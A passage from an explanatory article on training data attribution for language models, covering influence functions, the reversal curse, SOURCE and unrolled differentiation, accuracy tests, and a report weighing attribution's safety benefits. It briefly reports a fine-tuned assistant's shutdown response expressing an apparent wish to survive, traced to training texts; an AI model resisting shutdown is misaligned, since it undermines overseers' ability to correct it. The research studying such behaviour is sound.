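A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. The smaller model's influential text was a legal dispute over clips in a lift, while the larger model's included a passage that worked out an average step by step. The difference was smaller on simple factual questions, where even the 810-million-parameter model's top results often contained the answer.

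When choosing examples to print, the team skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and sometimes printed the second-, third- or fourth-ranked sequence instead of the first. But crowdworkers hired by the team, who saw only the queries and the top sequences, judged most of the sequences relevant.

The team concluded that the assistant's apparent wish to survive probably came from imitating such texts at an abstract level. They found no influential sequences about complex planning, but called this weak evidence against planning, since a model could have learned to plan from many examples that each had little influence.

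In the larger models, English training sequences also influenced responses in other languages. The team translated the shutdown query and a question about water into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence of each original query's top ten English sequences on the translations. The sequences had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Grosse said that for the shutdown query in the largest model, it was as strong as in English.

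On average, influence was spread evenly over the network's layers. It was mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When the team restricted the calculation to the middle third of the layers, the top results were usually the most abstract.

### Word order and the reversal curse

However, the models generalized poorly when the two parts of a fact were reversed. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential sequences all mentioned the presidency before George Washington's name. That order might be more common in the training text, so the team wrote their own sequences about Zorald Pfaff, a fictional first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording the fact hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence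 to that of the name alone, so the rest of the sequence contributed nothing.

Translation worked the same way. In one example, English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that this happens because a model represents the words it has read in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that starts with "George Washington" would update what the lower layers store about the name, but the model needs the upper layers to produce the name. They also warned that influence functions are local approximations, so ordinary training might still teach a model to reverse a fact in a way that the scores miss.

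A separate team, Berglund, Tong and colleagues, tested this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning models on facts about invented celebrities. They credit two of their co-authors with discovering the effect while working on another paper. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), one set of the data always gave the name before the description, and another set, about different people, gave the description first. When the prompt reversed the order, the models were no more likely to produce the right answer than a random one. This supports the influence result, though the models were fine-tuned on small amounts of data, and the effect was not tested in pretraining.

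Later work suggests that the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which is trained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping chosen parts such as names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

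### Limits and later tests

The 2023 study covered only four pretrained models, but the shutdown response came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The results therefore describe how a model could learn to produce such a response before fine-tuning, but do not explain why the assistant gave it. The search covered only a fraction of the training corpus and may have missed more influential passages. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the PBRF matches real training, and they expected the method to miss large changes such as the formation of new circuits in a network.

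In the harshest later test, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. They took harmful responses from the models and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was also harmful. The table gives the percentage of successes for Llama 2. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse curvature, while the last method compares the model's internal representations of the texts.

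| Method | 50% harmful data | 25% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

For a response explaining insider trading, DataInf's top result was an answer about recycling paper. The harmful examples did affect the model, since fine-tuning on them made it comply with over 90% of harmful requests, compared with under 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone.

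Li and colleagues gave three explanations. First, damping can outweigh the curvature, which turns the method into a plain comparison of gradients. Second, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has converged. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by about the same distance. The third explanation is the weakest, because influence functions multiply the parameter change by the gradient of $f$, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

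Another reply is that the test did not include EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues showed that stopping a LiSSA-style calculation after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ adds damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of 0.01, for example, stopping after a thousand steps adds about 0.1. The added damping could explain why LiSSA did little better than the dot product, but nobody has shown that EK-FAC would have passed the same test.

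*Under the Influence* tested K-FAC in small GPT-2-type models trained from scratch. For each of four grammatical features, it removed every sentence that could be found with that feature, retrained the model, and kept the test items that only the full model got right. It then ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version of an item minus their influence on the incorrect one. K-FAC did best on all four features. Up to 86% of its top ten sentences had the right feature for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", where a simple word search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences contained related grammar.

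Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one part. The paper describes the influence found in 2023 as mostly superficial, which is accurate for the 810-million-parameter model but not the 52-billion-parameter one. The paper's own models are closer in size to the 810-million-parameter model.

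### Better curvature

If part of the problem is a poor inverse, a more accurate one should help. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks that classify tiny images of digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. *Under the Influence* found no clear benefit from the same correction in language models, so the digit result may not carry over.

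In 2025, Wang and colleagues, including Bae, introduced ASTRA, a method that starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 2, EK-FAC estimates 2.5, and the gradient is 1. The exact answer is $1/2=0.5$, but EK-FAC gives $1/2.5=0.4$. Multiplying 0.4 by the true curvature gives 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the gradient. Dividing this shortfall by 2.5 and adding the result to 0.4 gives 0.48, and the next step gives 0.496. ASTRA does this in all directions at once, estimating the true curvature from small batches of data. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

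To test it, they retrained models on random halves of the training data and compared the results with the predictions. Averaging predictions over several trained models often raised the rank correlation from about 0.5 to 0.6. For an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This is good evidence that influence functions can predict the results of retraining on different subsets of the data. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because the only language model tested was GPT-2, fine-tuned on a small collection of Wikipedia text, and even that test required 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

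### Kronfluence and procedural knowledge

Bae also released Kronfluence, a software package that computes influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC. It works with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and researchers can use it on their own models without rebuilding Anthropic's code. *Under the Influence* used a competing library, Bergson.

The closest successor to the 2023 study is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Ruis, Mozes, Bae and other co-authors studied how models learn to reason. They examined models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, ranking documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data by their influence on answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

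For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each one. For mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents for these problems demonstrated a procedure, using formulae or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying a general method learned from many worked examples rather than retrieving answers.

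The shared influence across problems is the strongest part of this evidence because it does not depend on how anyone interprets individual documents. A document's absence from the top ranks, however, is poor evidence that the model did not learn from it. *Under the Influence* reports that documents supporting the answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

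## Attribution for models trained in stages, and the report on its risks

The shutdown response in the 2023 study came from an assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned after pretraining, and influence functions cannot treat those two stages separately. Bae, Lin and colleagues explained why in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the preprint of the SOURCE paper. To apply the formula to a model trained on one dataset and then another, researchers have to pool the two, which assumes that the final parameters are the best ones for both. But later training often makes a network worse at what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The formula also ignores when an example appeared in training. The PBRF does not solve this, because it describes changes around the finished model, not the effect of leaving an example out of an earlier stage.

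### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation follows the training run itself. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the average gradient of a batch of $B$ examples. A small change in the parameters before a step is multiplied by $\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{H}$ during it, so the step shrinks the change in steep directions and mostly preserves it in flat ones. If an example with gradient $\mathbf{g}_k$ was in the batch at step $k$ of a run with $T$ steps, that step's contribution to the final parameters is

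$$-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{T-1}\mathbf{H}_{T-1})\cdots(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{k+1}\mathbf{H}_{k+1})\,\mathbf{g}_k.$$

Adding up the contributions from every step that used the example gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to its weight.

Suppose gradient descent runs on the earlier data, 1, 2, 3 and 6, starting at zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and using all four points at every step. After ten steps the fit has reached 1.95, well short of the mean, 3. Without the 6's share of the gradient, the same ten steps end at 1.08, a fall of 0.87. The influence function predicts a fall of 1.01, because the inverse Hessian lets the parameter adjust fully, which would take many more steps. Unrolling predicts 0.78, which is closer but still not exact, because it is also a straight-line estimate.

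The usual calculation works backwards from the end of training and needs the parameters from every step. Storing 10,000 steps for a model with 120 million parameters, at four bytes each, would take almost 5 terabytes. The largest fully unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters. Earlier researchers had saved memory by unrolling only the last pass through the data, but this leaves out all earlier training.

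### How SOURCE works

SOURCE divides training into a few segments. Within each one, it treats the learning rate, the curvature and each example's gradient as steady, which turns the long sum over steps into a geometric series with a simple total. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps in the segment. In a direction with curvature $s$, SOURCE multiplies the example's average gradient by

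$$F(s)=\frac{1-e^{-ts}}{s},$$

where the classical formula would multiply it by $1/s$. The table compares the two for $t=100$. The last column is $e^{-ts}$, the fraction of an earlier change that is left after a segment of this length.

| Curvature $s$ | SOURCE weight | Undamped inverse Hessian | Fraction of earlier change left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.00005 |
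| 0.01 | 63.2 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 95.2 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The two weights agree in steep directions, where training has had time to converge, but differ by a factor of ten in the flattest direction. The learning rates in the segment add up to 100, so a constant gradient can't have moved the parameters by more than 100 times its size. A weight of 1,000 is therefore impossible.

Damping has a similar effect. The weight $1/(s+1/t)$ is 90.9 in the flattest direction, close to SOURCE's 95.2. Influence functions are therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The derivation also gives a value, $1/t$, for the damping term, which researchers otherwise have to choose by hand. In the example with four numbers, SOURCE with one segment predicts a fall of 0.78, the same as full unrolling to two decimal places.

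To combine the segments, SOURCE reduces each one's contribution by the fractions left after all the later segments. For a model trained on $N_1$ examples and then on a second dataset, the predicted change in the parameters from removing a first-stage example is

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\,e^{-t_2\bar{\mathbf{H}}_2}\,F_1(\bar{\mathbf{H}}_1)\,\bar{\mathbf{g}}_1,$$

where the bars mark averages within a stage. If both stages have $t=100$ and a curvature of 0.001 in some direction, the weight of 95.2 shrinks only to 86.1. At a curvature of 0.1, the second stage wipes out almost all of the first stage's effect.

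SOURCE estimates these averages from a few saved checkpoints. It uses EK-FAC for the curvature, so the software can apply $F$ to each eigenvalue separately. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and this avoids the negative values of $s$ that would make $e^{-ts}$ grow enormously. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A version that needs less computation averages the parameters within each segment first, then does the calculation once per segment.

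### Tests against retraining

Bae and colleagues used the same kind of test as the later ASTRA study, rank correlation with retraining on random halves of the data, with 100 halves and at least five runs on each. Their models ranged from a perceptron with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million, and the tasks included predicting the strength of concrete, classifying images and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the scores for a perceptron on Fashion-MNIST:

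| Method | One model | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK (influence with randomly compressed gradients) | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra (unrolling with the curvature set to zero) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn (gradient dot products at several checkpoints) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, cheaper version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
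| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra's low score suggests that unrolling helps little without good curvature estimates. SOURCE had the highest score on every task with one model, and with ten models it had the highest score on all but CIFAR-10 image classification.

The harder tests involved unfinished and two-stage training. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three passes over data in which 30% of the labels or target values had been altered. SOURCE still did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In the two-stage tests, one network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches and then from art paintings. The task was to trace the final network's behaviour on second-stage images back to first-stage examples. In these harder tests, SOURCE with one model usually beat the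 other methods with ten.

In the published version, Bae and colleagues also took 100 correctly classified test examples for each of several tasks, removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those ranked highest by any other method.

However, Bae and colleagues weakened the comparison with influence functions by giving them almost no damping ($10^{-8}$), whereas the 2023 study had used a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. SOURCE has the equivalent of damping built in, so some of its lead may come from handling flat directions better, which influence functions could also do with a well-chosen damping term. The segments do seem to help, since three usually gave better results than one.

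SOURCE may also be inaccurate for the pretraining of large language models, where gradients and curvature can change drastically. Using more segments would help but would require more computation. SOURCE needs checkpoints and training settings, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* treats attribution in that case as measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each training example, and proposes further training as the standard for this measurement.

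### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed predicting how removing an example changes the whole distribution of possible models. In a small regression test, removing one point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, an effect that a method based only on averages would miss.

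Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who include Grosse, also proved a connection between unrolling and influence functions. Let $r$ be the parameter change, per unit of weight removed, that unrolling tracks for one example. In a direction with curvature $s$ where the example has gradient $g$, each step updates it on average to

$$r_{k+1}=(1-\eta s)\,r_k+\eta g.$$

If $r$ settles, the two changes must cancel, so $sr=g$ and $r=g/s$, which is the influence function. In a flat direction, where the curvature is zero, nothing shrinks $r$, and any gradient makes it grow without limit. The proof therefore assumes that the example has no gradient in flat directions at the minimum. It also requires the learning rate to fall at a suitable pace and the training run to converge to a local minimum, which need not be unique. Unrolling then converges to the influence function plus a leftover part in the flat directions,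 which depends on the course of training.

In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the leftover part had almost no effect on them. This justifies using influence functions in neural networks better than the classical derivation does, but it applies only to long training. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, $t$ must reach about 3,000 before SOURCE's weight comes within 5% of the classical one. For networks whose training stops well before that, the theorem gives no reason to prefer influence functions to SOURCE.

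The distributional account offers another explanation for the poor results of leave-one-out tests. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that differences between training runs can hide the effect. This fits the SOURCE experiments, in which every method's score dropped sharply when Bae and colleagues removed only one example.

### Errors over long training runs

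Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where unrolling goes wrong. They tested an efficient version of SGD-influence, a 2019 unrolling method, rather than SOURCE. For each example, they repeated the training run with that example left out of one step and compared the result with the method's prediction.

One large source of error was SGD-influence's assumption of plain gradient descent. Most modern training uses AdamW instead, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version of SGD-influence that follows AdamW's updates. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects for some of their models, all trained with AdamW.

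| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

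Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Within a single step's batch, the AdamW version ranked examples almost perfectly near the end of a run and much less well near the beginning.

The criticism about optimisers applies only partly to SOURCE. Bae and colleagues had derived a version for optimisers such as AdamW, but it treats the rescaling of steps as fixed within each segment, so it omits how one example's gradient changes the rescaling. The straight-line error is harder to avoid, because SOURCE approximates the same kind of derivative. This is a problem for tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data, where the distance is longest. But SOURCE estimates an average effect over many possible runs, so errors specific to one run may matter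 less.

### The report on AI risk

In a short statement on social effects in the published SOURCE paper, Bae and colleagues wrote that attribution can help developers find the causes of misbehaviour, but that attackers could use it to choose which training data to corrupt. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) gave a longer discussion in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report written in mid-2024 and posted in January 2025. They considered whether attribution could work on the largest language models and whether it would reduce extreme risks from AI.

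The four authors, Deric Cheng, Bae, Justin Bullock and David Kristofferson, do not say who wrote which part, so the views are best treated as joint. The Future of Life Foundation originally commissioned the research, but the authors state that the views are their own. They also disclose that researchers from Convergence Analysis produced it and that both organisations exist mainly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. That gives them an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour attribution over other safety research.

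Cheng and colleagues expect the direct benefits of attribution to society to be marginal. It could help reduce false statements by chatbots, support audits of training data and provide a basis for paying the people whose work a model used. But they do not consider it critical to preventing any particular large-scale risk. False statements by chatbots, for instance, are only one source of misinformation, alongside recommendation algorithms and polarised news.

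They think the effect on AI capabilities is clearly bad for safety. A company that knows which data helps its model can choose better data and build smaller, cheaper models that perform just as well, which could speed up AI development. The 2026 error study gives some support to this concern, since Deng and colleagues got better models when they selected training data with their improved scores than with SGD-influence.

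The main potential benefit of attribution is for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers could check whether a model's answer draws on texts about deception or seeking power, or whether the model worked out a sum or memorised the answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attribution might make contributions to alignment similar to those of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

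Cheng and colleagues conclude that attribution may increase risk in the short to medium term, but that its benefits for alignment will likely outweigh this in the long run. They give reasons for expecting each effect, but mostly assert how the two compare, without estimating the size of either. They also compare attribution with mechanistic interpretability, but they do not show how much interpretability has reduced risk, so readers can infer little about scale from the comparison. Faster progress could also leave less time for alignment research, in which case the short-term harm would reduce the long-term benefit. They call the overall answer inconclusive and dependent on how one weighs these priorities.

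They could have made a stronger argument. They expect AI companies to fund attribution anyway because it improves the companies' products. If so, safety researchers who work on attribution would speed up AI development only a little, and could direct more of the work towards alignment. But some of the alignment benefit would also come without these researchers.

Later work supports parts of the case. In a 2024 study of procedural knowledge, Ruis, Bae and colleagues found evidence on whether language models memorise answers or work them out. IF-Guide used influence scores to make language models less toxic. Neither study examines deception or power-seeking, or compares the benefit with the effect on capabilities.

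Restricted access may also limit the benefits. Cheng and colleagues give four reasons for companies to keep their training data private: it is a competitive advantage, it may include material they have no right to share, it may contain personal information, and publishing it could lead to lawsuits. An attribution tool that returned training passages would expose the same data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that companies could return only passages from public sources, or name a source without showing its text. They think governments are very unlikely to require public access, but see a possible role for outside auditors who could run queries privately. Without some such arrangement, the alignment benefits would depend mainly on what companies choose to investigate.

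### Compressed gradients and storage

The report's technical case depends on compressing gradients. LoGra, a 2024 method that Bae developed with Sang Keun Choe and others, computes influence functions from projected gradients. A projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. A suitable projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which influence calculations need.

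In Cheng and colleagues' example, each training sequence has a list of 16,384 numbers, which the developer computes once and stores. For a new query, the software computes one more list, applies the inverse curvature in the smaller space and searches for the stored lists that match best. Producing the lists for all the training data would take about as much computation as one pass of training, but later queries would take fairly little.

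They estimate that storing data for 60 billion sequences would take about 1 petabyte. That many sequences produce about 983 trillion numbers, which fit in 1 petabyte only at one byte each. At two bytes each, a common format, they need about 2 petabytes, and at four bytes about 3.9. The error doesn't change their conclusion much, because they also say that storage may be in the single-digit petabytes, which a large AI company can afford.

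The choice of method is a bigger difficulty. Cheng and colleagues call influence functions the most practical option for large language models, but also fundamentally unsuited to models trained in several stages. They dismiss unrolling as too computationally demanding and do not consider SOURCE, although Bae and colleagues had posted it in May 2024. Bae and colleagues note in the published SOURCE paper that the method can work with LoGra. Storing a separate averaged gradient for each of three segments would triple the space needed, to about 3 petabytes at one byte per number, which is still within the range that Cheng and colleagues call feasible. Computing those gradients at several checkpoints would take more computation than one extra pass of training.

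### The forecast

Cheng and colleagues predicted that efficient and accurate attribution on the largest models would take two to five years, that is, until between mid-2026 and mid-2029. They allowed one to two years to show that compressed methods stay accurate and, in parallel, to develop ways to measure that accuracy. Testing inside a leading AI company would then take at least another year. They based these estimates, which they described as fuzzy, on the number of researchers and the recent rate of progress.

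By December 2026 the earliest date had passed, and the published evidence of accuracy still came mainly from small models. The largest model in the 2026 error study has about a billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size Cheng and colleagues assumed for a leading model in 2024. Its best score, 0.665, came from fine-tuning at a very low learning rate. ASTRA's test on a language model used GPT-2. The 2023 study and the one by Ruis, Bae and colleagues used much larger models, but neither retrained them to check its rankings.

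IF-Guide's success suggests that influence scores can be useful before they are very accurate, but the standard method had worked poorly. Cheng and colleagues also expected attribution to become practical for fine-tuned models first, and the progress on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B fits that. The two-year end of the forecast now looks too optimistic, at least for published work, while the five-year end is still possible. AI companies may have better unpublished results, since their reasons for keeping training data private also discourage them from publishing what they learn about it through attribution.
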